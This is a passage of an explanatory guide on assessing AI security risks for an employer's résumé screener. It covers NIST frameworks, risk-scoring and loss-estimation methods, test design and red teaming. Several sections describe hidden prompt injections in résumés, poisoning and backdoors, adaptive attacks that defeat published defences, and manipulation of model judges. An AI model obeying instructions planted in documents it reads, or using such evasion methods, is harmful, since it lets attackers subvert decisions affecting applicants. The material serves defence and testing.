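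The overlays are also voluntary. NIST tells organisations they may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so the employer can use the good parts of the outline without waiting for a final version. The employer should note in the register that the source is a discussion draft, because both the codes and the text may change.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second AI security project, which is further along than the overlays but less specific. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published that December as IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

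An outcome describes a result, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. One outcome in the framework is that the organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principle of least privilege. AC-06 is a single control that addresses part of this outcome. To achieve the whole outcome for the résumé screener, the employer might need AC-06, AC-05 and several other controls.

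Megas and colleagues consider each outcome under three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in an organisation's defences, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome and focus area, the draft gives a proposed priority from 1 to 3, some considerations and references to other documents. Unlike the overlays, which link attacks to controls, the Profile links AI to outcomes. Only Secure applies to the attacks in the employer's register, though an employer worried about AI-written phishing emails would also want Thwart.

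The priorities are probably the most useful part. According to NIST, heads of security said they were concerned about AI but were already busy with daily operations and needed help deciding what to do first. A ranking of outcomes could help an executive with a fixed budget, but it would be of little use to the HR data manager, who has to decide on Monday whether to accept a batch of interview reports.

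Feedback on the draft Profile shows how hard it is to write guidance that is detailed enough to use but does not quickly go out of date. According to NIST's summary of the January workshop, participants supported the Profile and wanted implementation-level resources, especially for smaller organisations and those already overwhelmed by adopting AI. They also asked NIST to avoid overly specific guidelines because the technology changes quickly. They wanted more use cases, more examples involving agents and a format they could filter, such as a workbook. How to assign accountability for AI security remained an open question.

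*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST released in August, lists similar themes, including the stability of the Profile over time and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance. These aims conflict only if one document has to meet both, and NIST could instead keep the Profile general and put the detail in the overlays, which it could revise more often. Megas and colleagues describe the two projects in roughly this way in the December draft, which calls the overlays "implementation-focused" guidelines. The arrangement is sensible, but organisations that asked for detail cannot benefit from it until NIST publishes the overlays.

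NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Profile during the workshop and the consultation, and held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. One session was to discuss how to clarify the priorities and considerations (NIST, 2026). The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and its status is "Reviewing Comments". Comments can improve the wording and expose omissions, but they are not evidence that organisations which follow the priorities suffer fewer successful attacks.

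### Mappings from outside NIST

An employer that needs a mapping now can look at three others. In 2025, MITRE published SAFE-AI, a framework for securing systems that contain AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that sets security standards for cloud services, published its AI Controls Matrix. The third is the OWASP AI Exchange, an open online guide to AI threats and controls that is separate from OWASP's top-ten lists.

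| Mapping | What it connects | How finely | Who has reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI control overlays | Attacks in the NIST taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls | Individual attack codes and controls, for one use case at a time | NIST staff, with public comment on an outline |
| Cyber AI Profile | AI considerations to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework | Individual outcomes, in three focus areas | NIST and MITRE staff, with public comment on a preliminary draft |
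| SAFE-AI | Threats drawn from ATLAS to SP 800-53 controls | Controls grouped by the part of the system under threat | MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threats to its own list of controls | Individual threats, each with its own controls | Volunteer specialists, in the open |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives to broad threat categories and to other standards | 243 objectives but only nine threat categories | The Cloud Security Alliance's working groups and public reviewers |

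SAFE-AI is the closest substitute for the overlays because it leads to the same catalogue of controls. MITRE divides a system into its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data, and considers the threats to each. This division would help the employer because the IT department is responsible for much of the environment, the vendor for the platform and the model, and HR for the data.

The difficulty is on the threat side, because SAFE-AI starts from ATLAS and the employer's register uses NIST codes. The employer would have to translate its five entries into ATLAS techniques before using the mapping, with all the risks of a crosswalk. It would do better to look up the threats to the data and the model by their descriptions and see which controls MITRE suggests. Where MITRE and NIST arrive at the same control from different catalogues, the match is more credible, but only a little,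 because MITRE staff also work on NIST's AI security projects and the two groups may share assumptions.

The OWASP AI Exchange is more practical for people who build or configure a system. Its contributors go directly from threats to countermeasures, many of them specific to machine learning. Against membership inference, for example, they suggest limiting the query rate and hiding or coarsening the model's confidence scores. The employer had to work out the same measures from SC-07(10), where NIST wrote only that "additional protections are needed". The Exchange also covers predictive models properly, which much recent guidance does not.

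The Exchange lacks the administrative side of SP 800-53. An auditor has an established procedure for checking AC-06 in SP 800-53, but has to devise one for a measure from the Exchange. The Exchange also changes continually, which keeps it up to date but means the employer should record the date it consulted a page. Volunteers review one another's contributions in public, so mistakes have a good chance of being noticed, though some pages are bound to get more attention than others.

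The Cloud Security Alliance created the AI Controls Matrix by extending its older matrix for cloud services. The strength of the new matrix is that it indicates which party is responsible for each objective, such as the cloud provider, the model supplier, or the customer. This is close to what the employer needs when it negotiates with its vendor. A companion questionnaire lets a customer ask a supplier about each objective, so the employer would not have to write its own.

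However, the matrix maps attacks to controls only coarsely. It has nine categories for 243 objectives, including one for data poisoning and another for model manipulation, which covers both evasion and prompt injection. The employer would therefore get a long list of objectives for "data poisoning" and no indication of which ones would help against a dishonest interviewer. The Alliance also runs an assurance programme in which suppliers are assessed against its matrices, so it benefits when more suppliers adopt this one.

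The employer can combine parts of each. It can keep the NIST codes in its register, choose measures against each attack from those in the Exchange, record each measure under the SP 800-53 control that fits it best, and use the Alliance's questionnaire to find out what the vendor does. For membership inference, the entry would read: "SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration: recruiters see bands instead of exact scores, and no account may submit more than 20 résumés a day. Owner: IT security manager."

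## Ranking the risks

Every owner in the register will want money and staff time. The HR data manager needs an analyst to compare interview reports, the IT security manager wants better logs, and the contract manager wants a lawyer to press the vendor for documents. The employer is unlikely to pay for all of this in one year, so it has to decide which attacks to deal with first.

To rank attacks, an organisation has to judge how easily or how often each one could succeed and how much harm it would do. The first judgement is usually harder. The organisation can score the attack using evidence about its own controls, or it can estimate how many times a year the attack will happen and convert that into a sum of money. The two methods can rank the same risk register in different orders.

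### Scoring feasibility from evidence

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Yixuan Huang, Basel Halak and Boojoong Kang describe a scoring method meant to give the same result to any two people who have the same records and follow the same rules. It has five steps:

1. Gather records that somebody else could inspect, such as configuration files, scan reports and logs. A manager's assurance that the system is secure does not count.
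2. Score each control from 0 to 3 against a written scale. The full list has 62 controls. For query limits, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to how people use the system. A control with no evidence gets 0.
3. Combine the control scores into a strength for each mitigation in ATLAS. These mitigations are broad, so a person has to decide in advance which controls count towards each one, and whether each control is mandatory or an alternative to others. The strength is μ = min(min A, max B), where A is the set of scores for the mandatory controls and B the set for the alternatives. An empty set counts as 3.
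4. Use the strengths to give each ATLAS technique a feasibility, F, from 0 to 3. A person again decides in advance which mitigations are core, meaning that they block the attack directly, and which are optional.
5. Set an impact, I, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe). This comes from the system's owner, because no configuration file shows how much harm an attack would do. If people disagree, the owner records the range and reports the higher figure.

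The rules for the fourth step run from the top down, and the first one that fits decides the result:

| Feasibility | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | At least one core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | At least one core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

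Feasibility describes how achievable an attack is for someone who already has the necessary access and can keep trying. It is not a probability, because it doesn't account for how many such people exist or whether any of them would attempt the attack.

Step 1 separates this method from a self-assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* describes a recent self-assessment, RAID-AI, in which security teams rate their own controls from 0 to 5 and nobody verifies the answers. Such a workshop is quick and may start useful conversations, but a team that overrates its backups will get a reassuring score. The Southampton researchers' method would require the team to produce the record of a test.

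#### Membership inference as an example

Suppose the employer applies this to membership inference, using its own simple rules. It treats restricting access and limiting queries as core mitigations, and monitoring as optional. For monitoring, it accepts either automatic abuse detection or a good audit trail.

| Mitigation | Evidence | Control scores | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access (core) | Recruiters have their own accounts, with permissions that depend on their role | Access control 2 | 2 |
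| Limit queries (core) | Each account can submit 20 résumés a day | Query limit 1 | 1 |
| Monitor use (optional) | The system keeps central logs but raises no alarms | Abuse detection 0, audit trail 2 | 2 |

The query limit is the weakest core mitigation, with strength 1, so F = 2. The employer might set the impact, I, at 2 because the attack could reveal that a named person had applied for a job. F × I would then be 4 out of a possible 9.

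Small changes in the evidence or its interpretation can change this result. Another assessor might argue that a limit on each account is at least as good as a limit on each customer and score it 2, which would lower the feasibility to 1. If the vendor removed the limit, the feasibility would rise to 3 regardless of the other controls. The monitoring score also looks generous, because central logs raise it even if nobody reads them.

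The employer also shows recruiters broad bands instead of exact scores, but this defence gets no credit here because none of the 62 controls clearly covers it. The method allows the employer to add a control of its own, but somebody has to notice that one is missing.

### The test on five projects

Huang, Halak and Kang tried their method on five open-source projects: three systems for running trained models (KServe, TorchServe and vLLM), an image-recognition library (Ultralytics), and a small demonstration program that classifies cassava leaves. They scored the 15 controls visible in a project's public files and used the scores to assess 54 ATLAS techniques. They set the impact of every technique at 2 because public code does not show where a system is in use or what depends on it.

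They then repeated the calculation for a hypothetical case in which up to eight of each project's controls, including incident response, vulnerability scanning and the ability to return to an earlier version, were raised to 3. They summarised each project by adding up F × I across all the techniques, which gives an index with a maximum of 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques with F = 3 before | Techniques with F = 3 after |
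|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell in every project, but the worst technique in each still scored 6, the maximum possible with an impact of 2. The improvements had left out core controls, such as access control and query limits, that are needed against some techniques.

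KServe's result shows how the total can mislead. The whole reduction of 14 came from seven techniques whose feasibility fell from 1 to 0. The 28 techniques at levels 2 and 3 did not change. A manager who saw only the index would think KServe had become safer, although the improvements affected only attacks that were already difficult. For the employer's register, looking at each entry is better than reporting a total.

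The researchers also made two changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatically generated list of software components and a security scan of new code. One technique in each project moved from 1 to 0. The result is modest, but anyone can trace it to particular files.

The test shows that the scores respond to evidence of better controls. Because nobody attacked any of the projects before or after the changes, it does not show that a technique with a feasibility score of 1 is harder to carry out than one with a score of 3. To check that, someone would have to try the techniques on systems with different scores and compare how often they worked.

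#### How far assessors agreed

A second assessor independently scored two of the projects, using the same files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by more than one level in only one. Huang, Halak and Kang conclude that such differences are unlikely to change the results much.

That may be too optimistic. In seven of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave the control a 0. A 0 matters most because a missing mandatory control in a core mitigation automatically gives the technique the highest feasibility rating. Many of the disagreements arose where a document described a practice but there was no evidence in the files that anyone enforced it. An employer would face the same problem with, for example, a policy that tells interviewers to be honest, so it should decide before scoring whether a written policy without proof of use gets a 0 or a 1.

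#### What the proofs guarantee

The method comes with formal proofs, which may give an auditor more confidence than they should. The researchers used a solver, a program that searches systematically for a combination of scores that would break a rule. They ran 302 checks covering four properties:

- Every mitigation strength and feasibility stays between 0 and 3.
- Every possible set of control scores produces a feasibility for every technique.
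- The result always follows the order of the rules, so a lower level never overrides a higher one that also applies.
- Strengthening a control never raises the feasibility of an attack.

The solver found no counterexample. The fourth property is particularly useful because a scoring system that sometimes gave an organisation a worse score for improving its controls would soon lose support. Proof is also better than testing here because a spreadsheet with 15 controls at four levels has about a billion possible inputs.

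The proofs concern the calculation, but a person still decides which controls count towards each mitigation, which mitigations are core and how much harm an attack would do. To show how much the first decision matters, the researchers repeated the assessment with two other mappings of controls to mitigations. When they treated every control as an alternative to the others, the improvements lowered the index by 10% to 23%, compared with 7% to 18% originally. When they made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 before and after the improvements.

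The same four proofs would hold for the all-mandatory mapping, because its scores stay in range and never get worse as controls improve. But the mapping is useless for ranking because it puts every attack in every project at the top. The researchers suggest trying a mapping on a few typical systems first and loosening it if more than about 90% of techniques reach the highest level.

They also keep all of these choices in one versioned file and record its identifier with each assessment. This lets a reviewer see the choices and dispute them, though it doesn't make them right. ATLAS changes every month, so without the identifier, the employer could update the mapping between two assessments and mistake a change in the rules for a change in the screener.

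#### The register in order of evidence

Applied to the whole register, the method might give the following result. The scores are invented, but they fit the situation described so far.

| Entry | Main reason for the score | F | I | F × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Poisoning | The vendor has sent no evidence of its controls | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (provisional) | The vendor has not said what reads the résumés | 3 | 2 | 6 |
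| Targeted Poisoning and Backdoor Poisoning | An analyst compares interviewers' reports only now and then | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Membership Inference | The query limit is fixed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evasion | Nobody has tested the screener with doctored résumés | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The top two risks rank where they do because the vendor did not respond. The method treats missing evidence as a missing control, so a vendor with excellent security that doesn't respond gets the same score as one with no security. Huang, Halak and Kang accept that this probably overstates feasibility, but they chose it so that nobody gets credit for controls they cannot show. The top of the list is therefore a poor guide to which attack will happen, but it helps the employer decide what to find out next, and asking the vendor takes very little effort.

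The products also need caution because the levels are ordered, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. An easy attack that does little harm (3 × 1) gets the same product as a difficult one that does severe harm (1 × 3). An executive might reasonably treat the two very differently, so the employer should keep both columns in the register.

### Estimating losses in money

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Hernan Huwyler argues that boards and lawyers need risks expressed in money so that they can set aside reserves, buy insurance and judge whether a control is worth its price. A risk score of 4 is little help to an executive choosing between an HR analyst and a new printer. Huwyler also considers the usual coloured grids of likelihood and impact arbitrary and inconsistent.

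The expected annual loss is the number of times a year an attack succeeds, multiplied by the average cost each time. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), an established method in cybersecurity, uses the same two quantities.

In this example with invented figures, the employer expects somebody to successfully poison the screener between once every 20 years and once every two years, or 0.05 to 0.5 times a year. Each success would cost between $100,000 and $2 million for lawyers, repeated hiring and a review of old applications. The expected annual loss is then between 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 and 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million.

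The upper figure is 200 times the lower one. The employer can narrow the range of costs by asking a lawyer for a quote and checking what it paid to fill its last few vacancies. If it settles on $500,000, the expected loss still ranges from $25,000 to $250,000, because nobody knows the frequency.

The assumed frequency of poisoning can decide the ranking. Say doctored résumés lead to 100 pointless interviews a year, at $1,000 each in staff time, so evasion costs $100,000 a year. Poisoning then ranks well below evasion at the low frequency and well above it at the high one. Both frequencies are guesses, and the employer has no data to rule out either.

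#### Monte Carlo simulation

A single expected loss also hides the difference between a small loss every year and a disaster once in a generation. Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with random inputs, keeps that difference visible. For each simulated year, the computer picks a random number of attacks based on their estimated frequency, draws a cost for each, and adds them up. After thousands of simulated years, the analyst can see how often a year's total exceeds any given amount.

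Huwyler suggests using the results to set a reserve, for example at the 95% value at risk, which is the annual loss exceeded in only one year in 20. In the poisoning example, this figure is very sensitive to attack frequency. If attacks are independent and every cost between $100,000 and $2 million is equally likely, the value at risk is zero at 0.05 attacks a year, because slightly more than 95% of years contain no attack. At 0.5 attacks a year, it is about $2.1 million.

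An employer using the lower guess would set aside no money for an attack that could cost it $2 million. Simulating a million years instead of a thousand would make both answers more precise but no more accurate. The main danger of the method is probably that its output looks more scientific than the guess it is based on.

#### Huwyler's taxonomy

To make such estimates possible, Huwyler sorts what can go wrong with an AI system into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. He links these to five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal, and reputational. Misuse mainly causes reputational and legal losses. Privacy attacks compromise confidentiality and lead to legal costs, such as fines for breaking data protection law.

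This is a sensible starting point for an estimate. For membership inference, the employer would look up privacy, find legal costs listed there, and ask its lawyer what a complaint from a former applicant might cost. Using the categories also helps it count losses that security staff tend to overlook. The paper has no table of frequencies or costs, and tells organisations to get them from experts and past data.

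Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from a public database and could classify all of them. This is a weak test because, with nine categories as broad as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs", an incident that fitted nowhere would be surprising. It would have been more informative to check whether two people put the same incident in the same category, as the Southampton researchers did when they checked agreement on their control scores. For example, prompt injection comes under misuse, but someone could easily put an injected instruction that makes a model produce false statements under unreliable outputs.

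The paper describes its incident data inconsistently. In the results section, the 133 incidents date from 30 May to 17 November 2025, and misuse leads with 81 cases (61%), followed by unreliable outputs with 36 (27%) and supply chain with seven (5%). The method section also refers to 133 incidents, but dates them from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common. An organisation that relied on the method section would spend money on checking for bias, while one that relied on the results might not, because biases hardly appear there. A smaller inconsistency is that the method section gives 52 detailed threats, while the abstract gives 53, which matches the paper's lists.

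Even if the results section is right, it reveals little about the résumé screener. Only nine of the 133 incidents belong to the six remaining domains, which include poisoning, privacy and adversarial attacks, but most of the risks in the employer's register fall in those domains. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them. Huwyler suspects that biases and drift are under-reported, since organisations often keep such failures to themselves.

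The employer also can't estimate its yearly chance of a supply-chain incident from the seven incidents or their share of the total alone. It would need to know how many AI systems were in use and how many of them resembled its own.

#### Counting attacks that failed

Successful defences can also make an attack look rarer than it would be without them. OWASP met this problem when it prepared the 2026 edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 incidents made up the other 25%. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although few of the incidents involved it.

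OWASP argues that few successful prompt injections reach the public databases because organisations work hard to block them. This is plausible, and an employer would be wrong to stop filtering résumés because it had seen no hidden instructions. But the same argument could shield any risk that experts believe in from contrary evidence. Counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones would help test it. If the employer's filter finds invisible text in 30 résumés a month, the threat is real even though none has reached the model, but if the filter finds none in a year, the employer has some reason to rank prompt injection lower.

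Incident data can also help correct expert rankings. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data and so rose two places. OWASP gives the data a quarter of the weight, which is a compromise with no deeper justification, though it has at least published the figure.

### Severity scores for agents

A third kind of number rates a single flaw instead of a whole register. Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP is adapting it to AI agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), on the grounds that the same flaw does more damage in a program that can act by itself.

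The assessor starts with the CVSS score and rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The rest is arithmetic:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default and reflects whether a working attack exists. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, and the features add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from "Low" to "High". In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because patching the original flaw would achieve little.

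The formula makes it hard to tell serious problems apart. OWASP's ten worked examples start in all four CVSS bands, from Low to Critical, but seven end up Critical and three High. OWASP also tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal and never to average them. This is statistically sound, but it leaves seven of the ten risks tied for the highest rank. The examples all assume weak mitigation, so real scores might spread out more.

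AIVSS is still under development. Ken Huang announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor provisional and intends to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. The scheme does not apply to the résumé screener, which ranks applications but has no tools and takes no actions. It would become relevant if the vendor added an agent that wrote to candidates and booked interviews.

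Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports a similar proposal for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, wants to rate them by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. The ratings would mostly help companies that build general-purpose models decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

### Choosing a method

Evidence scores suit decisions that the same people make repeatedly about controls they can change. The employer could score its register before each release of the screener to see which entries have improved, or send two competing vendors the same list of controls and compare what they can prove. Five or six entries are enough for this, rather than 54 techniques, and the owners can fit a few rules for each entry on one page. They need to agree on those rules before they see the scores.

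Estimates in money work best where losses are frequent enough to count. A bank whose fraud detector faces evasion attempts every day can measure how many succeed and what they cost. The employer could collect similar data on evasion by asking interviewers to note when a candidate clearly lacks the experience on the résumé, though some of those candidates will simply have lied. It has no comparable way to measure poisoning or membership inference, so it should give those estimates as ranges.

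A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose that the HR analyst's comparison of interview reports costs $10,000 a year and would halve the frequency of successful poisoning. At $500,000 per success, the comparison pays for itself if the frequency without it is above 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years. The employer's lowest guess was 0.05, so it can approve the comparison without knowing whether poisoning ranks above or below evasion. It should still check how much this result depends on the assumption that the comparison stops half of the attacks.

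The ranking should not depend on either number alone when someone other than the employer bears the harm. If a poisoned screener rejects 200 good applicants and none of them ever finds out, the employer may lose almost nothing. The attack would then rank near the bottom if the employer counted only its own losses, even though the applicants lost a fair chance at a job. The employer can account for this in the impact column by defining a severe impact as one that affects many applicants, however little the company loses. The executive responsible for the screener should write that definition, because the head of recruitment and the HR data manager would each be grading their own entries.

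## Testing the controls and accepting what remains

The evidence behind the employer's feasibility scores shows that its controls exist, but a control can exist and still not stop an attack. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source filter that removes hidden text from résumés before a language model reads them. The first version cannot handle PDF or word-processor files, so an employer could install it and leave most of its applications unchecked. A filter can also miss a kind of hidden text its designer did not anticipate, or raise alarms that nobody reads. The owner will probably find such problems only if somebody tests the system by attacking it.

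### From catalogue entry to test

A catalogue entry describes an attack in general, so the owner has to fill in the details before anyone can try it on the screener:

1. State the attacker's access and budget. An applicant can upload one résumé per vacancy and sees only whether an invitation arrives. The budget covers time, money and the number of attempts.
2. Define success, preferably as a change in what the employer does.
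3. Choose the attacks. Some can come from published collections, such as the taxonomy of attacks on résumé screeners in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025). Others should be adaptive, which means that the tester knows how the control works and tries to get round it.
4. Set the acceptance threshold, which is the worst result the employer would tolerate, and date it before the first trial.
5. Record the result, the version of the system and the date.
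6. Decide whether to release that version, fix it or give it up.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Barach compares each doctored résumé with the same résumé without the hidden text. An attack counts as successful if the model obeys the hidden instruction, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict moves into the best class. Without this comparison, a tester would credit the attack whenever a strong candidate got an interview on merit.

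A control can also look more effective than it is when testers count detections instead of changed decisions. Barach's benchmark has 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contain instructions to the screener. Half of these instructions use well-known wording, and the other half are paraphrased to evade the filter. The detector flagged 68 of the 72, but when filtering was the only defence, 12 of them still changed the screening decision.

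For the employer's register, the tests might look like this:

| Attack | What the tester gets | Success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with hidden text | One upload per application and two days to prepare | A weak résumé moves from "review" to "interview" | None in 100 |
| Evasion with visible keywords | The same | The same | At most 10 in 100 |
| Targeted Poisoning and Backdoor Poisoning | One interviewer's reports in one batch, two of them false | After the update, the chosen résumé moves to "interview" | None in 5 updates |
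| Membership Inference | A recruiter's account for five days, at 20 résumés a day | The tester correctly says whether the model trained on a résumé | At most 60 right out of 100 |

In the last test, half of the résumés should come from the training data. Someone guessing would then get about 50 right, and would get more than 60 right only about 2% of the time. The poisoning test needs a separate copy of the model, because a successful attack on the real one would cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The employer would have to agree on this with the vendor.

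Model Poisoning is missing from the table because the employer has no practical way to test for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on backdoors that, in theory, nobody could detect, and warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters as they would open-source software. The register should therefore list this attack as untested, alongside the vendor's evidence.

### What 100 clean trials show

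Suppose testers upload 100 résumés with hidden text and none of them changes band. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The clean result is therefore still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper bound. To get the bound below 1%, the employer would need 299 clean trials, which is feasible if a script does the uploading.

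Whether a 3% success rate for attacks is low enough depends on how many people try. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés in which around 1% contained hidden instructions. At that rate, an employer with 5,000 applications a year might receive 50 doctored résumés, of which one or two would work. A recruitment website that screened a million résumés would let through 300 doctored ones.

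The poisoning test is much weaker. Five updates without a successful attack leave an upper bound of 45% on the attack's success rate, so the test would expose a control that nearly always fails but could easily miss one that fails a third of the time. Nobody is likely to pay for 299 rounds of retraining, so the employer should record the 45% bound.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Barach's detector flagged none of 32 clean résumés, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 9%. If 10 of 1,000 real applications were doctored, a 9% rate would flag about 89 of the honest ones. Barach warns that the detector may not perform as well on real applicants, and recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them. Unusual formatting often reflects the software or templates an applicant had access to, so false alarms might affect some applicants more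 than others.

All of these bounds assume independent trials. Testers who repeat one trick under 100 different names learn little more than they would from a single trial. An attacker who learns from each failure violates the assumption more seriously, because the chance of success rises over successive attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker ran for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing almost completely, so a test that stopped at 100 rounds would have given them a perfect score.

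An applicant cannot submit 247 versions of a résumé to one employer, but could practise on a free trial of the vendor's product if the vendor offers one. The employer should ask whether it does before setting the attacker's budget.

The same paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter checked the model's output. This is encouraging for systems that have to keep a secret, because a filter can look for the secret in the output. Filtering helps the résumé screener much less, because a successful attack produces an ordinary high score.

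### How published defences fare

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises another 2025 study, in which all eight defences against indirect prompt injection failed more than half the time.

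Privacy defences show a similar pattern. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) covers membership inference against tokenizers, the components that split text into units for a language model. It measures attack success by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of members from non-members. One defence cut the AUC to 0.548 against an attacker who ignored it, but attackers who adapted to it reached 0.694.

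Besides its filters, ResumeShield puts the applicant's text between markers and tells the model never to follow instructions found there. Barach's most striking finding is that none of the 72 attacks worked with this fence in place, even with every filter switched off. However, Barach tested it on a simulated screener designed to follow every instruction outside the fence and none inside it, so the result follows from that design. Barach says the fence would only partly work on a real model. Nasr and colleagues tested a related defence that marks off text in the prompt, and the success rate was as low as 1% for standard attacks but above 95% for adaptive ones. The fence is easy to add and worth having, but the employer should not record a 0% attack success rate in its register based on the simulation.

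Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not what breaking it would cost. An applicant with one upload is a far weaker opponent, so the 90% figure does not predict how the screener would perform. But one capable person could develop an attack and sell the resulting template to thousands of applicants, who would need no skill to use it. The employer should test against an attacker with that seller's budget as well as one with an applicant's.

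#### Why the defences are weak

Vassilev and colleagues think only three kinds of defence against evasion have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing takes the most common prediction over many slightly altered copies of an input, and formal verification proves that small changes to an input cannot alter the output. All three take extra computing time and usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Smoothing's guarantees cover small numerical changes to an input, such as faint noise in an image, so they would provide little assurance for a résumé with an extra paragraph of keywords.

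Attacks are hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten detection methods and a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also cite a result that if a generative model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will make it do so. They still recommend testing before release, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too much trouble for most attackers.

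Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for robustness may become less accurate and less fair. In the tokenizer study, heavier pruning of rare tokens lowered the best attacker's AUC from 0.761 to about 0.591, but only after removing roughly 115,000 tokens. The employer should first make any changes that improve one quality without worsening the others. After that, it has to trade one quality against another, which it can do sensibly only if it measures attack success, accuracy and false alarms on the same version of the system and compares the results for different groups of applicants.

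Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences are often not comparable because researchers lack reliable benchmarks and work from different assumptions. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it, though this takes time. An employer that reads "blocks 99% of attacks" in a vendor's brochure should ask which attacks, how many, and whether the attackers knew about the defence.

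A test can be unfair even when the attack is strong. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an evaluation that kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same. The defence had a significant benefit in three of four cases or in none, depending only on what text it was allowed to read during scoring. This could happen with the screener if the filter received the original file in testing but only the extracted text in live use, so the test has to go through the real web form.

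### Red teaming

Red teaming means having people or programs play the attacker. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes an automated form in which one model writes the attacks, the target model responds, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. The paper suggests using an older model as the attacker, since its weaker safeguards make it more likely to write harmful prompts, and a newer one as the judge.

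Testing usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this rate varies between sessions, so a tester should repeat the exercise and average the results. The attempts also have to suit the application, because a résumé screener that resists requests for bomb-making instructions may still be vulnerable to a doctored résumé.

The judge may be the weakest part. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which changing the style of the answers made a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made a judge pass every harmful answer as safe. They recommend using several judges and having people check a sample. The employer can mostly avoid this problem because its tests count changes of band, which anyone can read off the screen.

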